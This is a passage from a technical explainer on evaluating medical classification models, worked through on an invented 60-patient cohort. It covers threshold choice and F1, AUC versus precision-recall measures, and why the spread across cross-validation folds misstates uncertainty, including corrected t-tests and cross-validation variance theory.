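The F1 ranking reverses, as it does for A and B. Raythatha and colleagues expect MedCLIP and the other general model to have a precision of about 3 percent at the natural prevalence.

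Specificity also depends on which patients make up the negatives. All 58 negatives in the test set had an injury to the liver, spleen or kidney, which can look like a bowel injury on a scan. MedCLIP's specificity was 0.33 in these patients and 0.84 in a separate group of 50 patients with no abdominal injury. Both groups contained only negatives, so prevalence cannot explain the gap. The four other models also had higher specificity in the uninjured group, but Raythatha and colleagues drew that group from the training data, so those models, unlike MedCLIP, may have already seen these patients.

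In a study with equal numbers of positives and controls, MedCLIP would have had a precision of 0.85 if the controls were uninjured and 0.57 if they had organ injuries. With the same specificities at the natural prevalence, its precision would be 0.12 and 0.03. A real emergency department sees both kinds of patient, so precision there would fall somewhere in between. Healthy controls in a small cohort can therefore inflate precision in two ways, because there are too few of them and they are too easy to recognise.

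### Where the threshold comes from

MedCLIP and Team Oxygen rank patients about equally well but use different rules for calling a patient positive. MedCLIP compared each scan with five text descriptions and called a patient positive if at least four matched. For Team Oxygen, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest Youden index (recall plus specificity minus one). Much of the 0.12 gap in F1 comes from this difference in rules.

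*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a model's scores contain no information, calling every patient positive maximises its expected F1. The resulting F1 is $2\phi/(1+\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the proportion of patients who are positive. With 42 percent positives this is 0.59, which is higher than Team Oxygen's 0.52. Lowering Team Oxygen's threshold until it flagged everyone would have raised its F1 and made it useless. In a cohort that is half positive, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.67, close to Model B's 0.72.

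Many papers use a threshold of 0.5 because it is the software default. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, this threshold gives a false alarm and a miss equal weight. It also rarely gives the best F1, as Lipton and colleagues showed. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the actual positives and the positive calls. Calling one more patient positive, with probability $s$ of having the condition, adds $2s$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1 the model can reach. For a calibrated model with a best F1 of 0.67, the best threshold is 0.33, and it is 0.5 only for a perfect model.

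When the threshold is chosen to maximize F1, a patient's classification depends on who else is in the cohort. In an example by Lipton and colleagues, a patient with a 10 percent probability is classified as positive if everyone else's probability is lower. In a large group where everyone else is at 50 percent, the same patient would need a probability above about 33 percent. A doctor deciding whether to operate has no reason to use a threshold that depends on other patients' probabilities.

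Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from several countries for reasonable decision thresholds for the ovarian tumour model, and the answers ranged from 5 to 40 percent. The model's F1 at a 10 percent threshold was 0.82, so its best F1 is at least 0.82. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1, so it would be at least 41 percent, above the clinicians' range. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low, F1 at the 10 percent threshold got worse.

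*Ethnic Variation in Lipoprotein(a) Levels in the Kazakhstan Population* shows the same problem with lipoprotein(a), a blood fat linked to heart disease. Most patients had atherosclerosis, and the cutoff with the highest F1 among Kazakh participants was 1.89 mg/dL, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.86. Accepted clinical cutoffs start at 30 mg/dL, and the paper warns against using the F1 cutoff in practice.

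Tuning the threshold on separate validation patients is legitimate. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared tuning on separate data with a fixed threshold of 0.5 across 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial and few of them medical. Tuning raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It raised F1 by 0.101 for random forests, which average many decision trees, but they gained nothing on a credit-card fraud data set.

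A paper that tunes the threshold of its new model and leaves the older ones at 0.5 could therefore show a lead in F1 that comes only from the tuning. The gain from tuning varied with the imbalance, peaking at 0.120 in tasks with 15 to 40 negatives per positive. Tuning lowered F1 by 0.009 in tasks with fewer than five negatives per positive, and the invented cohort has four. That cohort would also be too small to tune on well, because setting aside a quarter of its 48 training patients gives only 12 for validation, two or three of them positive.

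Choosing the threshold on the test patients inflates F1 because the search fits chance features of that cohort. Suppose one of the positives that Model B misses scores just below its threshold, with no negative in between. Lowering the threshold to include that patient raises B's true positives from 7 to 8 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.73. This gain is not evidence that the new threshold would also do better on the next 60 patients.

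In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, 10 percent of whom had major depression, and treated them as the whole population. The best cutoff in this population, by the Youden index, was a questionnaire score of 8. They then simulated 1,000 small studies by drawing samples of 100 participants each, and found the best cutoff in each sample.

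The chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17 percent of the studies. On average, the studies overstated recall by 6.4 percentage points, or by 1.8 points with 1,000 participants per study. When every study used the cutoff of 8, average recall was within one point of the true value at every sample size. A study of 100 had about ten positives, similar to the 12 in the invented cohort. Levis and colleagues maximised the Youden index rather than F1, but searching for the cutoff with the best F1 has the same flaw, and F1 rises with recall.

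This problem affects AUC much less. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a test for a viral disease in cats, resampled its cohort 3,000 times. The best threshold mostly fell between 3.62 and 17.42, while the AUC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990.

Setting the threshold from the harms of each error, as net benefit requires, avoids the inflation that comes from choosing it after seeing the results, provided it is set beforehand. This approach needs calibrated probabilities. If Model A's scores are systematically higher than Model B's, a common threshold of 10 percent compares their calibration as well as their ability to separate patients. A cohort with 12 positives is too small to check calibration well, so the comparison remains imprecise even when the threshold is fixed in advance.

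Another option is to fix recall and compare specificity. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, did this for eight models that interpret electrocardiograms, on a data set with 71 diagnostic labels. They set each model's threshold for each label so that recall was 0.8, then averaged specificity and F1 over the labels. Average specificity ranked the models in the same order as AUC, while the F1 ranking matched only in part. They trust specificity more than F1 because precision, which F1 includes, depends on prevalence, and the prevalences in the data set don't match those in the general population.

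For a single label with recall fixed at 0.8, F1 falls whenever specificity falls, so the two metrics rank the models identically. They can disagree only after averaging over labels with different prevalences. Raising specificity from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.023 to F1 for a label with 20 percent prevalence but only 0.003 for a label with 1 percent prevalence, while average specificity rises equally in both cases. The ranking by average F1 therefore depends partly on how common each diagnosis was in the data.

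Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing recall because a target of, say, 90 percent can imply very different probability thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, so the target doesn't follow from how serious each kind of error is. With only 12 positives, a model also can't meet every target exactly, since its recall can be 0.75 or 0.83 but not 0.80.

### The dispute over AUC and the precision-recall curve

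Some researchers object to AUC when positives are rare and recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under this curve is usually summarized as average precision, which is calculated by ranking patients from highest to lowest score and averaging the precision at each positive. A random ordering gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 0.20 in the invented cohort, while the AUC baseline is always 0.5.

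The argument for the precision-recall curve is that AUC can hide false alarms when negatives greatly outnumber positives. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance because the ROC curve divides false alarms by the total number of negatives, so even many false alarms are a small share of thousands of negatives. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the ROC curve is the same at prevalences of 50 and 5 percent, while average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that a large improvement in finding rare positives may barely change AUC. Some medical papers act on this view. For example, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects its final classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve.

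Two hypothetical models illustrate the valid part of these arguments. Each scores 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are positive. Model C ranks 40 negatives first, then all 10 positives. Model D ranks 5 positives first, then 80 negatives, then the other 5 positives.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average precision | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Patients to examine to find five positives | 45 | 5 |
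| Patients to examine to find all ten | 50 | 90 |

Nine of ten patients flagged by C can be healthy despite its AUC of 0.96. D's five correct calls at the top of its ranking raise its average precision a lot, but AUC gives them no extra weight. If the aim is to miss nobody, C is the better model, even though its average precision is far lower.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put this difference into a formula. For a threshold $t$, let $a(t)$ be the share of negatives who score above it and $c(t)$ the share of all patients who do. Then

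$$\text{AUC}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[a(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a(t)}{c(t)}\right]$$

AUC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, are both averages over the positive patients that depend on how many negatives score higher than each one. AUC weights these negatives equally, while AUPRC divides by the share of all patients who score above that positive, so false alarms near the top of the list count most.

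McDermott and colleagues also asked what happens when a model corrects one mistake, meaning a negative ranked directly above a positive. In the invented cohort of 60, any correction raises AUC by 1/576, or 0.0017. Average precision rises by 0.042 if the mistake is between the first and second patients on the list, but by only 0.0006, about 70 times less, if it involves the last positive, at rank 41. The choice between AUC and average precision thus depends on which mistakes matter, which imbalance alone doesn't determine.

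One recommendation is to use AUC when nobody knows how the model will be used, when missed cases have serious consequences, or when several groups of patients must benefit fairly. It favors AUPRC when false alarms are very expensive and fairness between groups is not at issue, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. On this view, the rarity of a disease is not by itself a reason to prefer AUPRC in a screening study.

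The advice about costly misses is weaker than the rest. Models C and D have the same AUC, although finding all ten positives takes 40 more examinations with D. AUC gives no extra weight to the low-scoring positives that a screening programme most needs to find, and it is better than AUPRC here only because AUPRC gives extra weight to the high-scoring ones. Recall and specificity at the planned threshold would compare the models directly.

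In support of the fairness argument, McDermott and colleagues proved that AUPRC favors improvements in the group with the higher prevalence under certain conditions, including perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5 and 1 percent, selecting models by AUPRC helped the higher-prevalence group and, in one version, lowered the AUC of the other. On four real data sets, the effect was mild and mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but it grew with the difference between them.

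Their search of 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPRC to be better under imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. Of the 257 with a citation, 135 cited no paper that makes the claim. The claim therefore spread with little support, but the evidence against it comes from the formula and the worked cases.

Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the clinical side. They see no grounds for calling AUC misleading, because it measures only how well a model separates patients with and without the condition. How much each type of error matters depends on the medical decision, not on prevalence, so it belongs in a separate measure. They object that AUPRC and F1 ignore true negatives, the patients spared an unnecessary intervention, and that AUPRC mixes separation with prevalence. They recommend reporting net benefit, AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted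 probabilities in each group. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this list.

The objection that average precision depends on prevalence is decisive for a study that recruits equal numbers of patients and controls, because the researchers chose that prevalence. It is weaker for a cohort of consecutive patients from the clinic where doctors will use the model. After a positive call, a doctor there needs to know the precision, which Van Calster and colleagues themselves describe as more clinically relevant than recall.

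*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of predicting missing connections in networks, found that AUC and AUPRC often ranked methods differently under class imbalance. It also warns that balanced test sets can lead to wrong conclusions, which supports testing at a realistic prevalence. But a disagreement between two metrics doesn't show which one is right.

A reasonable compromise is to report both AUC and average precision. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does this, and divides average precision by the prevalence to show the gain over a random ordering. With 12 positives, though, average precision is an unreliable basis for ranking models. Swapping two patients at the top of the list changed it by 0.042, as much as B's whole lead in AUC.

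### Choosing one primary metric in advance

Researchers who report AUC, precision, recall and F1 together can nearly always find one that favours their new model. If the four comparisons were independent coin tosses, a model no better than its rival would lead on at least one of them in 15 of 16 studies. The comparisons are not independent, but a model seldom loses on both precision and recall, because lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers proposing Model A can report that it finds more patients, which matters most in screening, while those proposing Model B can cite its higher AUC, precision and F1.

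In the trauma study, three of the five models each ranked first on different metrics. One had the highest AUC (0.68), MedCLIP had the highest recall and F1, and Team Oxygen had the highest specificity and precision. Raythatha and colleagues made AUC the primary metric because the models' thresholds came from different rules, and concluded that the general models separated patients about as well as the specialised ones. Al-Masud and colleagues also used AUC as the primary metric, citing McDermott and colleagues, and presented the specificity and F1 rankings as exploratory.

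*Predicting Adverse ICU Outcomes from Admission-Time Frailty and Nocturnal Sleep Fragmentation* reports six metrics and describes F1 and AUC as primary measures for comparing models. If the two disagree, as they do in the ECG benchmark, readers have no rule for deciding which model is better.

A primary metric prevents this only if the researchers choose it before they see the results and can show that they did. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance, and sharing code and data where possible, to prevent what they call performance hacking. The protocol should also fix the threshold rule, because researchers who can choose the threshold later can still choose among many F1 scores. Levis and colleagues advise reporting results at every cutoff, so that readers can see whether the researchers picked a favourable one.

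Nobody has specified a clinical use for the models in the invented cohort, so AUC is the natural primary metric. The main result would be B's lead in AUC, with its interval. Recall, precision and F1 would then describe what each model does at a stated threshold and prevalence. If the hospital wanted the model for a specific decision and its doctors had agreed on a threshold, net benefit at that threshold would be a better primary metric.

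## Why the spread across cross-validation folds is not the uncertainty of the score

Researchers still have to report the uncertainty in their primary metric. The standard deviation across folds is a poor estimate of this uncertainty because it depends mainly on the number of patients in each fold. In a small cohort, it can be much larger or smaller than the standard error.

### Fold scores from two or three positives

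Model A's recall over the five folds had a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If A had a 75 percent probability of finding each positive, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.29 across folds. The observed 0.25 is therefore not evidence that the model is unstable.

The mean and standard deviation of recall across folds also depend on which folds contain the three positives that A misses. With the same nine correct calls, the mean can range from 0.70 to 0.80 and the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.45.

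Changing the number of folds changes the spread even more. With two folds of six positives each, the typical standard deviation of recall across folds would be 0.18. With twelve folds of one positive each, every fold recall would be 0 or 1 and the typical standard deviation would be 0.43. The binomial standard error is 0.125 either way, because the cohort still has 12 positives. A paper that used two folds would report the smallest spread, although it would train each model on only 30 patients.

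### Averaging fold scores or pooling the predictions

Precision is also undefined in any fold where the model makes no positive calls. With B's error rates, this would happen in at least one of the five folds in about 37 percent of cohorts. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz warn that papers and software packages compute F1 and AUC across folds in incompatible ways, and that odd results in single folds go unnoticed. In *How can the F1-score help with dealing with class imbalance?*, Raschka distinguishes three ways of computing F1 in cross-validation.

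Researchers can compute F1 from the total counts across all folds, average the F1 scores of the folds, or compute F1 from the average precision and average recall. Suppose model B finds 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 of the positives in the five folds and raises one false alarm in the first fold and one in the fourth. Model A finds 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and raises 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2 false alarms. The table also includes a variant that leaves out the fifth fold, in which B makes no positive calls.

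| Method | F1, Model A | F1, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts, then compute F1 once | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average the F1 scores of the five folds | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Compute F1 from average precision and recall, with undefined precision set to 0 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Average the F1 scores, leaving out B's fold without positive calls | 0.62 | 0.74 |

B leads by 0.02, trails by 0.03 or leads by 0.12 on the same 60 predictions, depending on the method. Adding up the counts is the most sensible method here, because every patient counts once and no fold can have an undefined score. It gives no standard deviation across folds, but researchers can still bootstrap the patients to get an interval.

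Choosing between averaging and pooling is harder for AUC. Averaging the fold AUCs compares only patients scored by the same model, but it uses only 114 of the cohort's 576 positive-negative pairs. Pooling ranks all 60 scores together and uses every pair, but 462 of those pairs compare scores from two separately trained models, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

Pooling predictions across folds can push the AUC of an uninformative model below 0.5. Suppose a model gives every patient the share of positives in its training data, so that its AUC should be 0.5. In the folds with three positives, the training data have 9 positives among 48 patients, so each patient scores 0.188. In the folds with two, each patient scores 10/48, or 0.208. Patients in the folds with fewer positives therefore rank higher, and the pooled AUC is 0.44. With leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests one patient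 at a time, each positive would score 11/59 and each negative 12/59, so every positive would rank below every negative and the pooled AUC would be 0.

Pooling is still used. Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Manual of MEDiml*, describe software for predicting tumour types from medical images. In five cancer cohorts of 326 to 599 patients, they combined the predictions from ten test folds into one ROC curve, citing the problems of small data sets, and then compared models with DeLong's test. The smaller class had at least 79 patients in every cohort, so a difference of one positive between folds changes the training data much less than in the invented cohort. However, DeLong's test treats the pooled scores as if they came from one finished model, so it omits the variation from training on different patients.

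### Fold dependence

Dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds gives a standard error only if the scores are independent. In five-fold cross-validation on 60 patients, any two training sets share 36 of their 48 patients, and each patient used to test one model is also used to train the other four. Several misleading patients can therefore lower the scores of several folds together.

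Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single fold score across repeated studies, $J$ the number of scores and $c$ the average covariance between two of them. The variance of the mean score is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,c$$

Adding splits shrinks $\sigma^2/J$ towards zero, while the other part of the variance approaches $c$, which only more patients can reduce. In repeated cross-validation, $c$ also includes the effect of testing the same patients repeatedly.

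The spread of fold scores within one study does not include $c$. A shift that raises all the fold scores together leaves their differences unchanged, so the observed variance $S^2$ averages $\sigma^2-c$ across studies. Dividing it by $J$ gives $(\sigma^2-c)/J$, which is below the true variance of the mean score by exactly $c$, however many splits there are. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) attributes this formula's bias, when it is applied to the error rate, to the covariance between errors in different folds, and cites simulations suggesting that this covariance is inversely proportional to cohort size. The variance of a fold score shrinks at the same rate, so a larger cohort reduces the bias in absolute terms but not as a share of the variance.

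### Why one run cannot reveal the covariance

Two studies could each report an AUC of 0.78 ± 0.12 over five folds and still have different uncertainty. If the fold scores in the first study are independent, its standard error is 0.12/√5, or 0.054. In the second, the particular patients recruited also shift all five fold scores by the same amount, which has a standard deviation of 0.10. This raises the standard error to 0.113, about twice as large, but the reported results look the same because a shared shift doesn't change the spread across folds. Readers can't tell from a single run whether a shared shift or a better model raised the scores.

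Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data. The error rate shows why. Write 1 for each patient the model gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right, and let $\mu$ be the true error rate. Let $v$ be the variance of one patient's result, $\omega$ the covariance between two patients in the same fold and $\gamma$ the covariance between two patients in different folds. With 60 patients in folds of 12, the variance of the cross-validated error rate is

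$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{60}\,v+\frac{11}{60}\,\omega+\frac{48}{60}\,\gamma$$

One run gives three averages for estimating these quantities: the average squared result, the average product of two results in the same fold, and the average product of two results in different folds. Their expected values are $v+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$, which contain four unknowns. Combining these expected values with the weights above gives the variance plus $\mu^2$, so the researcher still has to subtract $\mu^2$. Using the square of the observed error rate to estimate $\mu^2$ always gives a variance estimate of zero, because the same weighted combination of the three averages equals that square.

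*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) extends the conclusion to repeated random splits and warns that ignoring the correlation can strongly underestimate the variance. Biased estimates can still be useful, but they need an assumption from outside the data about the size of the covariance.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) supplied such an assumption in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They objected that most significance tests in machine learning ignored the variability due to the choice of training set. Their correction applies to a paired comparison, in which researchers train and test both models on the same splits and record the difference $d_j$ between the models' scores in each split $j$.

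Let $\rho=c/\sigma^2$ be the correlation between the differences in two splits. The variance of the mean difference $\bar d$ is then $\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$, while the observed variance $S^2$ averages $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Dividing one by the other gives the factor that turns $S^2$ into the right variance:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}=\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

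The data cannot supply $\rho$, so Nadeau and Bengio set it equal to the share of patients in the test set. The reasoning is that two random splits that each test 20 percent of the cohort will, on average, have 20 percent of their test patients in common. The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ then becomes the number of test patients divided by the number of training patients, and the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac1J+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2}}$$

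Researchers compare $t$ to a t distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. They often apply the same formula to repeated K-fold cross-validation, although Nadeau and Bengio derived it for independent random splits.

For ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation in the invented cohort, $J$ is 50 and the ratio of test to training patients is 12/48, or 0.25. The factor is 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, compared with 0.02 in an ordinary t-test. The standard error is therefore larger by a factor of √13.5, or about 3.7.

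Suppose B's lead in AUC averages 0.04 over the 50 folds, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ordinary standard error is 0.017, so $t$ is 2.4 and the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. With the correction, the standard error is 0.062 and $t$ is 0.64. If the researchers ran 100 repeats and got the same average and spread, the ordinary $t$ would rise to 7.5 with no new patients, while the corrected $t$ would rise only to 0.66.

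The correction reduces this false confidence, but the test's remaining error rate depends on how close the assumed correlation is to the real one. Checking this requires simulations in which the true answer is known.

### Two roles for every patient

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula for the variance of cross-validation scores across repeated studies. The formula holds at any sample size, as long as every training set has the same size. The derivation starts from the fact that each patient affects the result both as a test patient, who can be easy or hard to classify, and as a training patient, who can make the models trained on them better or worse.

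The largest part of the formula, for K-fold cross-validation on $n$ patients, is

$$\operatorname{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much patients differ as test patients, $\sigma_T^2$ how much they differ in their effect on the trained model, and $\gamma_0$ how much the two vary together. For example, an unusual patient might be hard to classify and also mislead the models trained on that patient's data, which makes $\gamma_0$ positive. The exact formula adds a series of terms for the joint effects of two or more patients.

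Formulas that treat the model as fixed, like those for the standard errors of recall and AUC in the invented cohort, include only the variance due to the test patients. So does the sample variance of the patients' test results divided by $n$. O'Connell and Speiser checked their theory in simulations of a simple smoothing model on artificial data with 250 to 1,000 observations. For the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, the omitted training terms made up 45 percent of the leading part of the variance. A standard error without them would have been about a quarter too small. The training terms can also be negative, and then the fixed-model formulas overstate the uncertainty.

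In simulations with 100,000 data sets per setting, the measured variances were between 0.8 percent below and 6 percent above the values predicted from the effects of single patients and pairs of patients. Predictions from the effects of single patients alone were off by as much as 23 percent. When the model is stable, pair effects shrink with the square of the number of patients, so they are likely to matter more with 60 patients than they did with 250.

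### Why the number of folds hardly matters

Using more folds leaves the leading part of the score's variance the same, because each patient's share of the training and testing doesn't change. Many people believe that more folds raise the variance because the training sets overlap more. In five-fold cross-validation of 60 patients, the training sets have 5 × 48 = 240 places in total, and each patient fills four of them, or 1/60. In ten-fold cross-validation, each patient fills nine of 540 places, which is again 1/60. Each patient also makes up 1/60 of the testing in both cases.

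The argument assumes that a single patient has about the same influence on a model trained with 48 patients as on one trained with 54, which becomes more plausible as cohorts grow. The argument fails if a training setting depends on the size of the whole cohort instead of the training set. Under conditions that O'Connell and Speiser consider typical, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of all K-fold designs for scores that average over patients, despite its reputation for high variance.

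AUC is an exception because it averages over pairs of one positive and one negative patient. The fold AUCs use 114 of the invented cohort's 576 pairs with five folds and only 56 with ten. In the simulations, the AUC from ten folds had a higher variance than the AUC from five at every sample size. One remedy is leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one pair, trains on everyone else, and checks whether the model ranks the pair correctly. It covers every pair and never compares scores from different models, but it requires training 576 models for the invented cohort.

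Paired K-fold cross-validation is an alternative that takes less computation. Researchers divide the positives into five groups and the negatives into five groups, then hold out each combination of one positive and one negative group in turn. This requires training 25 models, each on about 48 patients, and compares every positive-negative pair exactly once. O'Connell and Speiser show that its variance is never higher than that of ordinary stratified K-fold with the same number of repeats. For a small clinical cohort and a model that trains in minutes, it is a better choice than averaging the AUCs of five folds or pooling the scores across folds.

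### What repeating the splits can remove

O'Connell and Speiser also separate sampling variance from split noise. Sampling variance comes from which patients the study happened to recruit. Split noise comes from how the researchers happened to assign those patients to folds. For $R$ repeats of K-fold cross-validation, the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}=\text{sampling variance}+\frac{\text{split noise of one run}}{R}$$

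Repeating cross-validation reduces only the noise from how patients are split into folds, and the spread between repeats estimates only that noise. A paper that gives the standard deviation of the averages from ten repeats could therefore report 0.78 ± 0.02 for a cohort whose AUC is uncertain by ± 0.16.

If the model is stable, the k-fold cross-validation score depends little on how the patients are split, because every patient is tested exactly once. The score from independent random splits depends more on the split. With five random splits that each test 20 percent of the patients, about a third of the cohort is never tested, and the variance due to test patients is 80 percent higher than with five folds.

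This difference also affects the corrected t-test. If the training patients had almost no influence on the scores, the five folds of one run would be practically independent. Dividing by the square root of five would then be about right, and the correction would make the standard error 50 percent too large. With ten repeats under the same condition, the corrected standard error would be only about 5 percent too large, while the uncorrected one would be 3.5 times too small. If training patients do have an influence, the correction can be too small, because it mainly accounts for repeated testing of the same patients. O'Connell and Speiser show that, to a first approximation, the correction is exact only when the effects of the training patients balance in a particular way.

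### How much precision does repetition buy?

Eve and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated splitting and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They set aside most of the data in large public data sets to measure each trained model's true performance almost exactly. They ran cross-validation on small subsets, testing on 20 percent of each subset, and compared the estimates with the true performance.

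The sample gain is the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give as precise an estimate as the average over many cross-validation splits. If every model made the same errors on the same patients, the gain could not exceed 5 with a test share of 20 percent, because five test sets of that size already cover the whole subset.

In an artificial regression task with 1,000 training samples, the gain after 200 splits was 4.8 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, and 4.9 for a method that averages many decision trees. It reached 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws random features at each training run. On tissue images and on reviews of restaurants and shops, the gain after 20 splits reached about 11.

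Unstable methods gain more because two of their models often make different errors on the same patient. Testing that patient again with a newly trained model then adds information about the average performance of the learning procedure. Eve and colleagues give an approximate formula for the gain after $K$ splits:

$$G_K\approx\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,w}$$

The redundancy $w$ is the test share multiplied by the correlation between the errors of two models on the same patients. With a test share of 20 percent and a correlation of 1, $w$ is 0.2 and the gain approaches 5 as the number of splits grows. With the same test share and a correlation of 0.5, $w$ is 0.1, and the gain is 6.9 after 20 splits and approaches 10. The redundancy can be measured after three splits, and in 663 simulated configurations it predicted the ranking of the gains well (rank correlation −0.81).

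Retraining a model with several random seeds on one fixed split does less, because any luck in the selection of the test patients remains.

### Reconciling the two results

According to O'Connell and Speiser, one run of K-fold cross-validation already has nearly the lowest possible variance. Eve and colleagues recommend splitting repeatedly, and found that the gains were still rising after five splits in every setting they tested. The gains were similar for repeated K-fold and random splits, so the type of split doesn't explain why the two papers disagree.

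Much of the difference arises because Eve and colleagues measure the gain against a single split that tests 20 percent of the data, whereas one five-fold run tests all of it. For a stable method, a single five-fold run should therefore give a sample gain of about 5. Gains above 5 occur for unstable methods, whose split noise is large. O'Connell and Speiser's theory allows for this, since their claim that split noise is negligible for K-fold assumes that the joint effects of several patients are small.

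The two studies also differ in whether they include the variation that arises because some training sets produce better models than others. Eve and colleagues remove it by subtracting each trained model's true performance from its score before they calculate the variance. O'Connell and Speiser include it. A claim about learning procedures has to allow for this variation, so the sample gain overstates how much repetition narrows the full uncertainty.

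Even a large gain would leave the invented cohort too small to compare the two models reliably. A gain of 15, the highest in the long simulation, would make a test set of 12 patients as informative as one of 180, 36 of them positive. Detecting a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 required about 220 positives when the two models' AUCs had a correlation of 0.5. Gains were also smaller at the smallest sizes that Eve and colleagues tested, from 5 to 100 labelled samples.

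Repeating the split still helps to rank models. When Eve and colleagues compared two language models on reviews, one model usually won on a single split but occasionally failed to learn, which lowered its average below the other's. A single split identified the model with the better average in 24 percent of runs, and 20 splits did so in 56 percent. Cross-validation ranked the models correctly far more often than significance tests within one cross-validation run detected a true difference, and this remained so with more splits.

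When a model is unstable, repeating cross-validation is worth the computing time because the average score depends less on one lucky split. Researchers should base the reported uncertainty on the number of patients, not the number of splits.

### Reading "0.78 ± 0.12"

Suppose a paper on the invented cohort reports an AUC of 0.78 ± 0.12 over five folds. A reader can infer that the AUCs of the five folds averaged 0.78 and typically lay about 0.12 from that average, but the true AUC could easily lie outside the range from 0.66 to 0.90. For 12 positives and 48 negatives, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.084 and a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.94. That interval does not include the variation from training on different patients.

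A spread of 0.12 also doesn't show that the model is stable. A fold with two positives and ten negatives has 20 positive-negative pairs, and the Hanley-McNeil formula implies a typical fold standard deviation of about 0.20 for an AUC of 0.78. Five fold scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and a true spread of 0.20 would produce an observed spread of 0.12 or less in roughly one run out of six.

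Overlapping spreads don't show that two models are equally good, because they don't show how the models compare within each fold. Suppose A's fold AUCs range from 0.65 to 0.95, and B ranks one more positive-negative pair correctly than A in every fold. The ranges overlap almost completely, but B's AUC is higher in all five folds, by 0.05 in the folds with 20 pairs and 0.037 in the folds with 27.

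That consistency is weaker evidence than it appears. The average lead is 0.045 and its standard deviation is only 0.007, so even the corrected t-test gives a $t$ of about 9, which would count as a significant difference. But the lead comes from five pairs out of 114, and the standard deviation is small because fold AUCs can change only in coarse steps. If the folds were independent, one of two equally good models would win all five in one study out of 16. The t-test also assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which five numbers on such a coarse scale do not.

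Narrow spreads that don't overlap, such as 0.70 ± 0.02 and 0.80 ± 0.02, don't show on their own which model is better either. They could be spreads across seeds or across repeated averages, and either way both scores depend on the same 12 positives. Judging the difference requires both models' scores for each patient and, for a cross-validated table, each patient's test fold.

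## Simulation studies of confidence intervals and significance tests

The formulas for confidence intervals and significance tests rest on assumptions, such as a value for the correlation between folds, which nobody can measure in one cohort. Simulations can show how much a wrong assumption matters, because the researchers define the population and know the true score. They draw many samples and calculate an interval or run a test on each. The share of intervals that contain the true score is the coverage. When two models are equally good, the share of tests that declare a difference is the Type I error rate.

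### Coverage and width for one trained model

André and colleagues simulated confidence intervals for the score of a single trained model. They took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, such as grading eye disease from photographs or finding abnormal forearm X-rays. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the whole population. They then drew thousands of samples at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250 images and calculated several kinds of interval from each one.

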